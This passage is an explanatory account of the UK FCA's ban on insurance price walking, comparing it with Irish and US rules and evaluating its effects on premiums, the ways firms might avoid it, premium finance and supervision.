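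Some specialist policies have no close match, and so no ENBP. For these, the firm must instead avoid systematically discriminating by tenure. Its renewal price should not be materially higher than what the customer would pay elsewhere for similar cover as a new customer. This test is vaguer, and it applies where the FCA thought the risk of price walking was higher.

### Rules against evasion

A firm could keep Joan's premium at £195 and add a £30 renewal fee. The FCA had not seen many firms raise fees at renewal, but it expected the practice to become more attractive after the ban. It therefore barred firms from systematically charging higher fees to renewing customers than to new ones.

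Other provisions cover less obvious methods. A firm should not give long-standing customers worse service or cover, or close a cheap sales channel so that it can compare them with customers from a more expensive one. It should not set up a new company to handle renewals, or sell customers a superficially different policy, if the main effect is to charge them more. It also should not communicate with long-standing customers in a way that is likely to discourage them from shopping around.

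These provisions rest on a general rule that firms must not systematically discriminate against customers because of their tenure. Some firms worried that the draft rule amounted to a cap on margins, since a renewing customer can become more profitable for innocent reasons, such as costing less to serve. The FCA replied that profits could rise, but that the difference between the cost of the risk and the final price should not rise systematically with tenure.

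The rules apply to every firm that sets part of the price, and each is responsible for its own part, such as an insurer's net price or the charge a broker adds to it. When a broker moves a renewing customer to a different insurer, the customer is new to that insurer but not to the broker, so only the broker has to apply the renewal rule that year. The FCA dropped a proposal to make firms check each other's compliance, but firms must still report another firm in the chain if they learn it may be breaking the rules. Firms should also tell the FCA about changes to a pricing model that create a material risk of harm, such as adding factors that closely track tenure.

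### The rest of the package

The FCA also made it easier to opt out of auto-renewal. Firms must let customers do so at any time, by at least the same methods they offer for buying a new policy. A firm that sells online can no longer make customers phone to opt out. The draft rules would have required every firm to accept opt-outs by phone, by post, and by email or online, but online-only firms objected to the cost. The rules cover home, motor and most other consumer insurance. The FCA excluded health and pet insurance because a customer whose policy lapsed by mistake could lose cover for an existing condition.

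The 2021 package also required firms to review at least once a year whether each product offered fair value, meaning a reasonable relationship between its price and its benefits. This requirement covered nearly all general insurance, and products such as life cover, regardless of when they were launched. Firms had to consider value over the whole time customers were likely to keep the policy, including later renewals. The fair value requirement is the main protection against price walking for pet or travel insurance sold on its own, where the ENBP rule does not apply. Assessing fair value takes much more judgement than comparing two prices.

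Firms also had to send the FCA regular data on premiums, policy numbers and expected claims costs, broken down by sales channel and each year of tenure up to ten or more. The FCA dropped some of its more demanding proposals, including a count of customers paying high or very high prices, which could have been compared directly with the 6 million in the market study.

Finally, one senior manager had to attest that the firm "is, and has been, complying" with the pricing rules, or explain why they could not. The firm chose the manager, who answered for the whole firm even if other people had supplied the information. If the FCA later found price walking, it intended to hold both the firm and the manager to account. Firms in Gibraltar, which supplied at least 20% of UK motor insurance, are outside the UK's regime for senior managers, so a director had to sign instead.

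### The alternatives

In its 2019 interim report, the FCA considered several other ways to limit price walking, including a ban on setting margins according to how likely a customer was to switch. This would have targeted the method most firms used, but firms can use other factors as proxies for a banned one. If a firm set prices with a neural network trained directly on profit, the regulator would also have to decide whether the network was predicting how likely customers were to switch, even though nobody could find that prediction in it.

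Another option was to cap price increases, as some respondents to the later consultation asked. But a tight cap would sometimes stop insurers from passing on higher claims costs, while a looser one would still allow price walking. With a 5% annual limit, for example, a policy that starts at £175 could cost £285 after ten renewals even if the risk never changed.

Automatic switching would have moved some existing customers to the price their insurer offered equivalent new customers. The FCA suggested restricting it to people who had renewed several times or were paying high prices. This would have helped the customers who were overpaying most, without requiring them to do anything. It would also have given insurers a reason to raise prices until switching took effect, and then start raising them again.

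The FCA also considered making firms publish the price gaps between their customers, or tell customers that their price had risen because they had not switched. It already doubted that disclosure would be enough, since people with limited financial skills or high barriers to switching might not benefit. By then it had also seen disappointing results from its 2017 rule on renewal notices.

Experience abroad counted against some other ideas. Hungary used to let insurers change prices only during one week each year. The publicity encouraged people to switch, but the FCA doubted that a similar week in the UK would help those who still didn't switch. Italy had banned auto-renewal for compulsory motor cover. The FCA considered making auto-renewal opt-in, but rejected this because more people might accidentally become uninsured.

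### Checking the price without understanding the model

An investigator can test a renewal price by running the same customer, with the same risk information, through the firm's pricing system twice, once as a renewal and once as a new customer from the same channel. The new business price must include any incentives. If the renewal price is higher, the firm has broken the rule. The test works equally well on a spreadsheet, a model with 400 factors or a neural network. The investigator does not need to know why the prices differ or whether anyone intended the difference.

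The firm needs to have kept the version of the system it used that day. The investigator also has to examine the choices behind the ENBP, such as how the firm defined its channels or filled in missing information. The FCA therefore requires firms to record how they resolved any ambiguity in the rules. These records might include pricing committee minutes and analyses of whether similar customers got different prices.

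The data that firms regularly send to the FCA can't replace this test. The IFoA suggested that firms report the ENBP, but it is not among the main figures the FCA decided to collect. The FCA acknowledged that averages could point to a problem but couldn't confirm that individual prices complied, because customers with different tenures may also have different risks.

To reduce this difficulty, it added the average premium that each group of renewing customers had paid the year before. Suppose customers at their fourth renewal pay £260 on average and those at their third pay £240. If the fourth-renewal group paid £258 last year, their average premium has risen by only £2, even though the £20 gap between the groups might look like price walking.

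A firm that passes the test can still charge similar customers different prices. The FCA allows renewal prices below the ENBP for any reason, so an insurer with an ENBP of £200 could offer £180 to a customer who seems likely to leave and £200 to a similar customer who seems likely to stay. The insurer would still be using its retention model to find people who will pay more. The rule limits how much more they pay, because the insurer also has to win new customers at £200.

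The ban also doesn't help customers whose insurer charges everyone high prices, so the FCA kept the 2017 message encouraging long-standing customers to shop around.

### Ireland's first-year discount

Ireland banned price walking in home and motor insurance on 1 July 2022, six months after the UK, but let insurers keep discounts for new customers. Under the Central Bank of Ireland's *Insurance Regulations 2022* (2022), insurers can't charge a customer at their second or later renewal more than an equivalent customer at their first renewal. The price can therefore jump once, after the first year. One option in the FCA's 2019 report would similarly have allowed introductory discounts but no further increases in margin after the first year.

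Joan's case shows the difference. Before any ban, she paid £1,305 over six years. If an insurer needed the same total from a customer who stayed six years and whose risk did not change, it could charge the following prices.

| | First year | First renewal | Fifth renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | £175 | £195 | £250 |
| Irish rule | £175 | £226 | £226 |
| UK rule | £217.50 | £217.50 | £217.50 |

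Under the Irish rule, customers who stay longer than six years gain because their price stops rising at £226, but someone who leaves after one renewal pays £401 in total instead of £370. People who switch every year can still pay £175 each time, so they still have a reason to shop around, and insurers still have a reason to spend money attracting them.

Farrell and Klemperer's model of switching costs predicts this pattern of one increase followed by a constant price. In a market that fit their model, the Irish ban would change nothing.

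To enforce the Irish rule, the regulator has to compare a customer's renewal price with what the firm would charge an equivalent customer at their first renewal. Outsiders can't easily do this, because they would have to be an insurer's customer for a year before they could get a first-renewal quote. A suspicious British customer can roughly check their renewal price by getting a new quote from their insurer through the same website, though prices may have changed since the renewal notice. Competition also puts less pressure on the Irish benchmark, because comparison websites list new-customer prices, not first-renewal prices.

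Other parts of the Irish package resemble the UK's. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank implements new Insurance Regulations* (2022) announced better information and reminders for customers whose policies renew automatically. The bank had also proposed that insurers review their pricing every year and tell new customers when a price includes an introductory discount, according to Arthur Cox's *Central Bank publishes final report on differential pricing*. The rules also protect small companies with a turnover of up to €3 million, which count as consumers, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft (2023).

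Irish law required the Central Bank of Ireland to report to the finance minister on insurers' pricing practices by 8 January 2024. The bank's *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations in the Private Car and Home Insurance* analysed the market after the ban. The minister responsible for insurance said in the Government of Ireland's *Minister Carroll MacNeill welcomes the Central Bank’s Review of Differential Pricing Regulations* that the ban had been designed for the Irish market so that customers could still benefit from shopping around. This explains why Ireland kept the discount, but it is not evidence that the ban reduced what customers pay overall.

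### US limits on price optimization

In the United States, each state regulates its own insurers. State laws generally prohibit "unfairly discriminatory" rates, and regulators usually take this to mean that price differences should reflect differences in expected costs. Price walking conflicts with this principle even if the insurer otherwise treats new and existing customers alike.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings the state regulators together, published a white paper on price optimization in 2015. The association found no agreed definition of the term, so it described practices that might break state law. These were adjustments to an individual's rate based on how they respond to price or how likely they are to shop around, stay, ask questions or complain. In the paper, it accepted that new and renewing customers with the same risk might pay different prices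 while an insurer moved people onto new rates.

That exception matters because a gradual transition can itself be used to charge some customers more. In 2013 Allstate, one of the largest US motor insurers, asked Maryland's regulator to approve a plan for moving existing customers to new rates. The news organisation The Markup and the magazine Consumer Reports analysed the filing in 2020 and found that the plan would have given only tiny reductions to many customers who were overpaying according to Allstate's own risk model, while allowing the largest increases for people who already had the highest premiums. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory, and in 2014 it told insurers that price optimization violated state law.

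Because Allstate had to file the plan, Maryland could stop it before customers paid the new rates, and journalists could later check its effects. But a filing may not show why an insurer chose a price. Suppose an insurer's cost data would justify raising two groups' rates by anything from 2% to 10%. It chooses 3% for the group that shops around and 9% for the group that does not. Both increases fall within that range, so to prove price optimization the regulator would need evidence of how the insurer chose them.

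California also regulates the inputs. Its motor insurers must use three rating factors, and each must affect the premium more than any factor outside the three, as the FCA noted in its comparison of other countries' rules. To enforce this, a regulator has to measure how much each factor contributes to the price. This is fairly simple when a formula multiplies a base rate by a series of published numbers, but much harder when a factor's effect depends on hundreds of others.

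| Rule | What it restricts | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Renewal prices above the new business price | Both prices for the same customer and channel |
| Ireland | Later renewal prices above the first-renewal price | Both prices for equivalent customers |
| California's motor rating factors | The influence of other factors on the price | How much each factor contributes |
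| US limits on price optimization | Individual adjustments for willingness to pay or stay | The pricing method and the reasons for choosing a price |

The US principle is stricter than the British rule in one respect. A UK insurer can give a discount to a customer who is likely to leave and charge her neighbour the full £200, even if both pose the same risk. Under the approach in the 2015 white paper, that difference in price could be unlawful. A US regulator would have to find out that the insurer based the discount on her likelihood of leaving, whereas the FCA only needs to check that neither neighbour pays more than a new customer would.

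## What happened to prices after the ban

The evaluation by Chan and colleagues clearly shows that after the ban, insurers charged new customers about a quarter more than before, while existing customers' prices barely rose. It is much less clear whether the ban made insurance cheaper on average.

For the evaluation, the FCA went back to the firms in its market study. In 2024 it collected records on about 10% of customers from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, for policies that started or renewed between January 2019 and March 2024. The sample contained nearly 8 million home records and 12 million motor records. These insurers wrote about 80% of home premiums and 57% of motor premiums in 2022.

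### Prices before and after

The table shows the average price that customers paid, including add-ons, fees and instalment charges but not tax.

| | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +26% |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | 0% |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +24% |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +5% |

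In home insurance, the gap between existing and new customers fell from £95.38 to £49.17. Almost all of the change came from new customers paying more, since existing customers paid only 49p less. But an unchanged price is a cut in real terms when other prices are rising, and claims were getting more expensive. Insurers' average expected claims cost on a home policy went from £92 to £138. (This comparison is rough, because several firms changed how they estimated claims during the period.)

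Existing home customers still pay £49 more than new ones. Part of the gap may be due to differences in the homes insured. Chan and colleagues also point out that the changing mix of customers can make average margins rise with tenure, even if every renewal price is legal.

In motor insurance, by contrast, new customers already paid £20.76 more than existing ones before the ban, and £109.19 more after it. The FCA counts this as a success because long-standing motor customers are cheaper to insure. They have usually been driving for longer, and the insurer knows more about them.

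Suppose an insurer expects £360 of claims from a new customer and £300 from one who has renewed for years. If it charges both £450, its margin is 20% on the new customer and 33% on the existing one. If it has to cut its margin on the existing customer to 20%, that customer pays £375. This removes the price walking but opens a £75 gap between the two customers' prices.

The gap could also have widened because new customers had become riskier, so margins are better evidence than prices. Before the ban, average margins rose with tenure in motor insurance and in all three types of home insurance. Afterwards they still rose, but much less steeply.

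None of this shows how the ban affected the overall level of prices, because other things were also changing them. Lockdowns in 2020 and early 2021 kept cars off the road, which reduced claims and premiums, so motor insurance was unusually cheap in the period before the ban. Repair costs then rose sharply. In the year to the third quarter of 2023, insurers reported increases of 16% for paint and 11% for spare parts.

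When the ban began, average premiums fell. Between the last quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, they dropped by 5.9% for motor insurance, 6.6% for combined home policies, 7.8% for buildings insurance and 12.0% for contents insurance. They then rose again, most of all for motor insurance. Chan and colleagues found that, after adjusting for general inflation, premiums in 2022 and 2023 were similar to those before the ban.

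### Estimating the effect of the ban

The ban applied to every firm, so Chan and colleagues could not measure its effect in the usual way, by comparing firms that had to follow it with firms that did not. They instead compared policies by how much firms had price walked them before the ban, reasoning that a firm that had never price walked had little to change.

The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) sorted policies into about 15,000 groups by firm, sales channel and type of cover. Many groups were too small to analyse, but the rest contained nearly all the policies. The evaluation measured each remaining group's exposure to the ban by estimating how many percentage points the margin rose for each extra year of tenure, after allowing for the customer's age, area and product.

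They then fitted this equation to the price of each policy:

price = group's usual price + effect of the month + β × exposure × after

"After" is 1 for policies that started or renewed from January 2022 and 0 for earlier ones. The month effect accounts for anything that moved all prices together, such as inflation, so β measures how much more, or less, prices changed in groups with higher exposure.

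Suppose the average price rises by £52 in a group that never price walked, and by £40 in a group where margins had risen by five points a year. The method attributes the £12 difference to the ban. The method is called difference-in-differences because it compares one change with another.

For motor insurance, β was about −£2.47 per point of exposure. The published figures imply that average exposure fell by about 2.7 points after the ban. Multiplying the two gives the headline saving of £6.63 per policy, with a 95% confidence interval of £0.68 to £12.59. The central figure is only about 1.3% of the average motor premium after the ban.

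The researchers found no significant effect on home insurance prices. For combined buildings and contents policies, the central estimate was a price rise, but the uncertainty was large enough that prices may have fallen.

### How reliable the motor estimate is

The annex repeats the motor calculation with different choices of data and controls. The table shows these results converted to pounds per point of exposure, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

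| Version | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, without the most extreme 5% of prices | −£2.47 | −£4.69 to −£0.25 |
| Without the most extreme 0.5% | −£2.10 | −£5.30 to +£1.10 |
| With all prices | −£1.67 | −£5.53 to +£2.18 |
| With controls for age, area, vehicle and tenure | −£1.57 | −£4.68 to +£1.54 |
| With a simpler measure of exposure | −£2.33 | −£4.77 to +£0.10 |

Every version shows a saving, but only the main one is statistically significant. The true ranges are also somewhat wider, because the calculation treats exposure as exact when it is an estimate. The FCA acknowledges this and says correcting it would have taken too much computing power. It prefers the main version because groups with high and low exposure had similar price trends before the ban, which made extra controls unnecessary, and because some extreme prices were unrealistic.

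In the annex's separate estimate for new motor customers, prices rose by about £6.14 *less* for each point of exposure. This result is significant in every version that estimates it separately. It is more awkward because new customers lost their introductory discounts, so their prices should have risen most where price walking had been heaviest.

Sales channels might explain this result. In the half of the groups with higher exposure, 42% of policies came through price comparison websites, compared with 5% in the other half, where most customers bought directly. If website prices rose more slowly than direct prices after 2021 for some other reason, the estimate would wrongly count the difference as an effect of the ban. The FCA notes that its calculation allows for each group's usual price. That corrects for a constant price difference between channels, but not for one that changes over time.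 The similar trends before 2022 are reassuring, but they predate the surge in inflation.

The method also assumes that the ban had no effect on groups that had not price walked, and the FCA says it cannot be fully confident of this. A firm that had to cut some renewal prices could raise prices on its other policies to make up the lost revenue. A firm that had never price walked could raise its prices because its rivals were no longer selling first-year policies so cheaply.

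In the earlier example, prices rose by £52 in the group with no exposure and £40 in the exposed group. Suppose £15 of the £52 rise came from rivals withdrawing their discounts because of the ban. Without the ban, prices in both groups would have risen by £37, so the ban made both groups more expensive. The method would still estimate a £12 saving. It can show that prices at price walking firms fell relative to prices elsewhere, but it includes any effect the ban had on the whole market in the effect of the month.

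Other problems could make the estimate too low. Many firms told the FCA that they had changed their pricing before January 2022, so part of the ban's effect may fall in the "before" period. The researchers also measured exposure only in 2021 and assumed it had been the same in 2019 and 2020. Groups that had already cut back on price walking by 2021 would look less exposed than they had been.

The evaluation is therefore strong evidence that price walking declined and weak evidence that motor customers saved a few pounds each on average.

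### Forecast and outcome

The FCA's coding error had also affected its forecast of how much customers would switch. After correcting the error, the FCA forecast that lower prices would save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years, up from £3.7 billion. Motor insurance accounted for £2.5 billion of the savings and home insurance for the remaining £1.7 billion.

To compare the outcome with the forecast, Chan and colleagues multiplied £6.63 by 27.9 million motor policies to get a saving of £184.9 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at 3.5% a year, that adds up to £1.6 billion. The range is £163 million to £3.0 billion, so the motor forecast could still be right. The coding error changed the total forecast by £0.5 billion, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what actually happened.

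There is no estimate to compare with the £1.7 billion for home. The FCA suggests that home insurers may face less competitive pressure, because the ten largest had about 80% of their market in 2022, compared with 65% in motor. It also accepts that its method may have missed a small effect.

The ten-year total assumes that the saving stays at £6.63 every year, but the data cover little more than two years. A price index reported in Actuarial Post's *Sharp downward trend in car insurance premiums slowing* shows car premiums later falling by 13% to 18% a year over five quarters, and then by 9%. The consultancy EY found in 2024 that the ratio between new and renewal premiums in motor insurance was moving slowly back towards its pre-ban level, according to CFOtech UK. Some price walking may have returned, but falling prices would also move the ratio that way for a while, because new customers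 get the lower prices first and existing customers have to wait until they renew.

### Switching and cover

The FCA had expected about £1 billion in further benefits over ten years, mostly because customers and firms would spend less time and money on unnecessary switching. In its evaluation, it compared attrition (the share of policies that customers did not renew with the same firm) in 2020 and 2022, but did not measure these benefits directly.

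Attrition rose a little among newer customers and fell among long-standing ones, as the FCA had predicted. The FCA reasoned that people who like to shop around now found it easier to leave, because firms had to make auto-renewal simpler to cancel, while loyal customers had less need to leave. But overall attrition hardly changed, going from 26% to 25% in home insurance and from 39% to 40% in motor. Chan and colleagues conclude that the savings should be about as large as forecast, which is hard to reconcile with the slight rise in motor attrition. The data don't distinguish customers who switched from those who gave up insurance altogether, as some may have done when prices jumped in 2023.

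Lower prices would be worth less if firms had also reduced cover, and the evidence on that is mixed. Average claim payouts were stable until 2023, but many later claims were still unsettled when firms submitted their data. Home policies had higher cover limits, especially for long-standing customers. Motor policies had higher compulsory excesses, the part of a claim that customers must pay themselves.

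The researchers also checked whether firms had removed features such as legal cover or windscreen repair from their standard policies, and found little change. Their sample may have missed some of the change, because a quarter of the sampled firms sold no basic "essentials" car policies. Go.Compare, a price comparison website, reported that the number of these policies had almost tripled since the ban began. Some firms may use them to get around the ban, though households short of money also had reasons to want cheaper cover.

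### Independent estimates

The most detailed independent study covers people shopping for motor insurance. *Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 8 million enquiries made from 2019 to 2023 on Compare the Market, the largest comparison website for motor insurance. For each enquiry, the data include the customer's details, every quote and any policy the customer chose. A typical customer received 64 quotes from 26 firms.

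The ban changed how insurers set these quotes. Once a firm has to charge new and existing customers the same price for a product, cutting that price to win new customers also reduces what it earns from existing ones. Coen and colleagues therefore expected products with many existing customers to become less competitive. As they expected, for each type of customer, the products that had sold well to similar people in the previous two years became less likely to offer the cheapest quote. The change began in January 2022, with no sign of it beforehand, which makes the ban a convincing explanation.

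The third of firms with the most existing customers also launched new products, expanding their ranges from about four products each to six, while other firms' ranges stayed much the same. A new product has no existing customers, so a firm can price it cheaply without giving a discount to customers on its older products.

In the study, the median customer would pay 40% more by staying with last year's product than by taking the cheapest quote on the website. Some had chosen a more expensive product in the first place, perhaps because they liked the brand. After subtracting that initial difference, the median was still over 20%.

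This is consistent with the FCA's finding that price walking declined. The ban applies to the gap between a renewal price and what the same firm charges new customers for the same product, whereas the 40% is the gap between a renewal price and the best offer from any firm. That second gap is still large, but Coen and colleagues cannot tell whether it has grown or shrunk since the ban, because they could not see the renewal prices that firms offered before it.

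Nor do they estimate the effect on average prices, since they only observe quotes on the website. Their theoretical model shows why the average could go up. Two firms compete for customers who each buy insurance twice. A share λ of customers never shop around the second time, and without a ban the firms charge them K, the most they can. K and the other prices here are amounts above cost. Let c measure how strongly customers prefer one firm to the other, and δ be what £1 of profit next year is worth today. The average price for everyone who shops around is then:

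c − δλK ÷ (2 − λ)

Suppose half of customers stay put, c is £50, K is £140 and δ is 0.95. Shoppers pay about £6 above cost and stayers pay £140, for an average of £39. With a ban, the average price in the model rises to about £56. Stayers pay much less, but firms compete less hard for new customers, so shoppers lose more than stayers gain. The ban lowers the average price instead if firms could otherwise push renewal prices high enough. The model also leaves out what firms spend to win customers, which the FCA expected the ban to reduce.

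An earlier paper, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), used published figures from 2013 to 2018 to model home insurance as a simple game between insurers and customers. It predicted that the ban would raise the average renewal price from £244 to either £250 or £288, whereas the FCA expected the price to fall. In the evaluation's data, existing home customers paid almost exactly the same in cash terms after the ban, despite higher claims costs, which fits the FCA's expectation better.

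### Who gained and who lost

Customers who stay with one firm for years probably gained, and those who switch every year probably lost. The evaluation does not describe who is in each group. Long-term customers could be vulnerable people who struggle to shop around or wealthy people who don't bother, while frequent switchers could be keen bargain hunters or people on tight budgets who relied on introductory discounts.

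The study of comparison website quotes gives some indication of who lost out in motor insurance. Coen and colleagues estimated how likely each customer was to search again a year after buying a policy. Young drivers, people with cheap cars and people out of work through sickness or disability were all less likely to do so. Before the ban, these customers were valuable to win because a firm could raise their prices later. Between 2019 and 2022, the cheapest quote rose by about 13% more for a customer who was 20 percentage points less likely to search again.

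The researchers attribute this to insurers withdrawing discounts as the ban approached. That is plausible, but the rise was gradual and began before the FCA had proposed the ban, so it could partly have another cause, such as young drivers' claims becoming more expensive. Half of the people in the data were under 30, compared with 14% of drivers, because the website attracts people looking for their first policy.

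The press release that accompanied the FCA's evaluation, *Premium hikes driven by claims costs*, described the loyal customers who had paid more as "often vulnerable". The evaluation does not report whether vulnerable people gained from the ban. Chan and colleagues attribute this to data that described policies rather than customers. However, firms had supplied each policyholder's date of birth and full postcode, which the FCA could probably have used to compare price changes by age and between richer and poorer areas, as its market study had done with margins.

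## Avoidance, errors and supervision under the ban

The ban limits a renewal price to what the same firm would charge a new customer for the same product. A firm with several brands or products can therefore obey the rule on each of them and still earn more from customers who stay. Chan and colleagues describe two ways of doing this but name no firm that has used either.

### Cycling prices between brands

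Suppose a firm sells car insurance under two brands, A and B. Every customer carries the same risk, and each policy costs the firm £200 a year in claims and expenses. The firm charges £180 for A and £250 for B. A ranks well on comparison websites and gains 10,000 customers a year. B attracts few new customers and shrinks by 10,000 a year. After two years, the firm swaps the prices.

| Year | Brand A price | Brand A customers | Brand B price | Brand B customers | Firm's profit |
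|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £180 | 30,000 | £250 | 30,000 | £0.9m |
| 2 | £180 | 40,000 | £250 | 20,000 | £0.2m |
| 3 | £250 | 30,000 | £180 | 30,000 | £0.9m |
| 4 | £250 | 20,000 | £180 | 40,000 | £0.2m |

In year 3, the firm raises the price for brand A's existing customers from £180 to £250. It also quotes new customers £250 for brand A, so no renewal offer exceeds the equivalent new business price (ENBP). But a customer who joined brand A in year 1 and stayed has paid £860 by the end of year 4, while one who moved to brand B in year 3 has paid £720.

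Brand A on its own would lose £1.4 million over the first two years and make £2.5 million over the next two. With the brands at opposite stages of the cycle, the firm makes a profit every year. Chan and colleagues mention this smoothing as an advantage of running several brands.

Cycling is a cruder method than price walking. The firm has to raise brand A's price for new customers as well, so it loses sales of that brand. When it cuts the price again, the customers who stayed pay the lower price too. Someone who never leaves brand A pays £215 a year on average, and their price doesn't keep climbing as Joan's did.

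The rules on closed books also limit the price of the more expensive brand. If brand A attracted too few new customers at £250, the firm would have to base brand A's renewal prices on a similar product, which could well be brand B at £180.

### Launching a cheaper tier

The second strategy needs only one brand. Suppose a firm charges £240 for its standard car policy. It renames this policy Gold and launches a Bronze version at £190, without legal cover or a courtesy car. Leaving these out saves the firm £10 per policy. New customers mostly see and buy Bronze, while existing customers receive renewal offers for Gold at £240. A new customer would also pay £240 for Gold, so the offers are within the limit, even though existing customers pay £50 more for cover that costs £10 more to provide.

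The firm can repeat this later by merging products or encouraging customers to move between tiers. Chan and colleagues consider the strategy less flexible than brand cycling. The closed-book rules apply here too, so if sales of Gold fell far enough and Bronze were the most similar product still on sale, the limit for a Gold renewal would be about £200.

The same prices could also come from an honest attempt to offer people a cheaper option. The FCA's rules forbid moving customers to a superficially different policy if the main effect is to charge them more, but some people want less cover for less money. The FCA says it has to judge each firm's product and brand strategy case by case.

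After the ban, basic "essentials" car policies spread, and Coen and colleagues found new products at firms with many existing customers. Both would make tiering possible, but neither shows that firms were avoiding the rules. Two firms in the FCA's sample had launched essentials policies before the ban.

The FCA found little change in the features of standard policies, which is fair evidence against "hollowing out", or removing features to make a policy cheaper. It is weaker evidence against tiering, because a firm can launch a Bronze tier without changing the features of its older policy. Comparing the price gap between tiers with the cost of the extra cover would be a more direct test.

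Data on tenure would not be conclusive either. In year 3 of the two-brand example, every brand A customer pays £250 regardless of tenure, so brand A's figures show no price walking. If the regulator combined the two brands' data, it would see longer-standing customers paying more on average, because many of them joined brand A when it was cheap. But the same pattern can arise lawfully when customers who care less about price choose a more expensive product and stay with it.

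### Add-ons and monthly payments

A firm that earned less from renewals might try to make up the money on extras. The ban stops it from charging renewing customers more than new ones for add-ons or credit, but the firm can still raise those prices for everyone. Chan and colleagues don't report profits on extras, but they do report how much customers spent on them on average.

| Average per policy | Home, 2019 to 2021 | Home, 2022 to early 2024 | Motor, 2019 to 2021 | Motor, 2022 to early 2024 |
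|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core policy | £218 | £230 | £398 | £449 |
| Credit for monthly payment | £6 | £5 | £25 | £28 |
| Add-ons and other charges | £24 | £26 | £23 | £21 |

(The last row is what remains of the total price after subtracting the other two, and is approximate because the figures for credit cover fewer policies.)

There is little sign of a general shift towards extras. Credit made up about 5.5% of the average motor customer's total price before the ban and 5.6% after it. Its share fell in home insurance. Firms could still have earned more of their profit from extras without much change in customers' spending, for instance if an add-on became cheaper to provide and the firm kept its price the same. An average could also hide large increases at a few firms.

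Credit for paying monthly, which the industry calls premium finance, was a separate concern. The customer borrows the annual premium and repays it in instalments with interest. An annual percentage rate (APR) of 25% adds about £63 to a £500 premium repaid in 12 equal monthly payments starting a month later.

In July 2025, the FCA published interim findings from a study of premium finance. According to HFW's *FCA focus on retail insurance*, a law firm's summary of those findings, around 60% of customers were paying APRs of 20% to 30%, and almost 20% were paying more than that. Many had little financial resilience, and a growing share could not pay in one go or borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Interest-free instalments were much more common in home insurance than in motor, partly because firms selling directly to customers found it easier to cover the cost of monthly payments within the premium.

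Margins on premium finance ranged from 14% to 62% across types of provider between 2018 and 2023. This shows that premium finance could be very profitable, but not that profits moved there because of the ban, since the range combines four years before the ban with two years after it.

Some commentators also suspected firms of "double dipping", which means charging customers interest for paying monthly and also charging them a higher premium because they pay monthly. Suppose an insurer charges £500 to someone who pays annually and £530 to an otherwise identical customer who pays monthly. At 25% APR, the second customer pays about £597 in total, including £30 in extra premium and £67 in interest.

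The rules allow the extra £30 only if the firm has an objective and reasonable basis for it. Some insurers said that people who pay monthly make more claims. If so, the higher premium reflects risk, but otherwise the firm is charging people more for being short of cash. A regulator can check by comparing the claims of monthly and annual payers who are otherwise alike. The FCA said it would deal case by case with any firms whose evidence did not support the difference in price.

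At the interim stage, the FCA ruled out a single cap on APRs, compulsory interest-free credit and a ban on commission. It published its final report in February 2026. Hughes (2026), in *FCA ends premium finance probe looking like a tired parent*, was unimpressed. *FCA vows to keep pressure on premium finance APRs* (McGee, 2026) reports that in October the regulator promised to "continue to put pressure" on firms to keep lowering their APRs. That wording implies that some rates had already fallen and the FCA still thought some were too high.

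### How the FCA looks for breaches

The FCA has relied on three main sources to find breaches of the pricing rules. One is an annual attestation by a senior manager, which firms first had to submit by 31 March 2022, according to the FCA's *PS21/11*. That attestation covered core policies, add-ons, premium finance, renewal fees and incentives for new customers. The FCA investigated firms that could not attest.

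The second is the pricing data that firms submit, broken down by customer tenure. If a firm's margins rise with tenure, the FCA asks it to explain why. The third is information from outside the firm, typically a series of reports from customers whose premiums went up at renewal.

Attestations, tenure data and customer reports have different weaknesses. A manager can honestly attest that a firm complies without knowing about a fault in its software. The FCA reviewed how firms had satisfied themselves that they did not discriminate by tenure, and asked them to address any shortcomings. Tenure data can expose a pattern that nobody at the firm has noticed, but a lawful change in the mix of customers can produce a similar pattern. Customer reports help when many people notice a sudden price increase. They are least useful for people who overpay but are unlikely to complain themselves, such as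 Mr A, whose nephew had to complain for him.

Most of the breaches the FCA found were technical errors. In some cases, a customer's details changed but a system fault left the change out of the price calculation. A few firms had misunderstood the rules. The FCA found no evidence of deliberate attempts to avoid the rules, and says firms compensated the customers affected.

Any error that raises a renewal price above the ENBP breaks the rule. Suppose a fault stops an insurer from recording changes of address. A thousand customers have moved to safer areas and now pay too much, and another thousand have moved to riskier areas and pay too little. Only the first group's prices break the rule. A list of breaches will therefore contain only overcharges, even if the errors were random. To find out whether a firm's errors tend to favour the firm, an investigator would need to count the undercharges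 as well.

Firms also have a weaker commercial reason to look for errors that overcharge inattentive customers who renew anyway, because the extra profit may be mistaken for good performance, whereas undercharging will show up as a loss.

Technical errors in applying the rule can be expensive. In September 2023 Direct Line, one of the largest UK home and motor insurers, announced that it had miscalculated the ENBP for some renewing customers. These customers had paid more than they would have as new ones, and Direct Line expected to repay about £30 million.

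Chan and colleagues call technical errors "a common occurrence" but say their frequency is not unreasonable. They don't give the number of breaches, customers affected or total compensation, so it's hard to judge what "unreasonable" would mean. The evaluation found some groups of policies in which margins still rose with tenure after allowing for age and location. These were not common, and FCA supervisors concluded that most did not involve a breach, usually because firms could explain the rise by the mix of customers.

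The finding that firms mostly tried to comply is plausible because it fits the sharp fall in price walking across the market. The finding that no firm tried to avoid the rules is less secure, because checks for renewal prices above the ENBP would miss brand cycling, which keeps every renewal price within that limit.

### What compliance cost

The FCA asked firms what the whole package of rules had cost them and compared the answers with its forecast. It classed firms with more than £500 million in home and motor premiums as large.

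| Average cost per firm | Forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms, one-off | £2.2m | £5.0m |
| Large firms, one-off | £9.4m | £6.3m |
| Small firms, each year | £0.3m | £0.8m |
| Large firms, each year | £0.7m | £1.2m |

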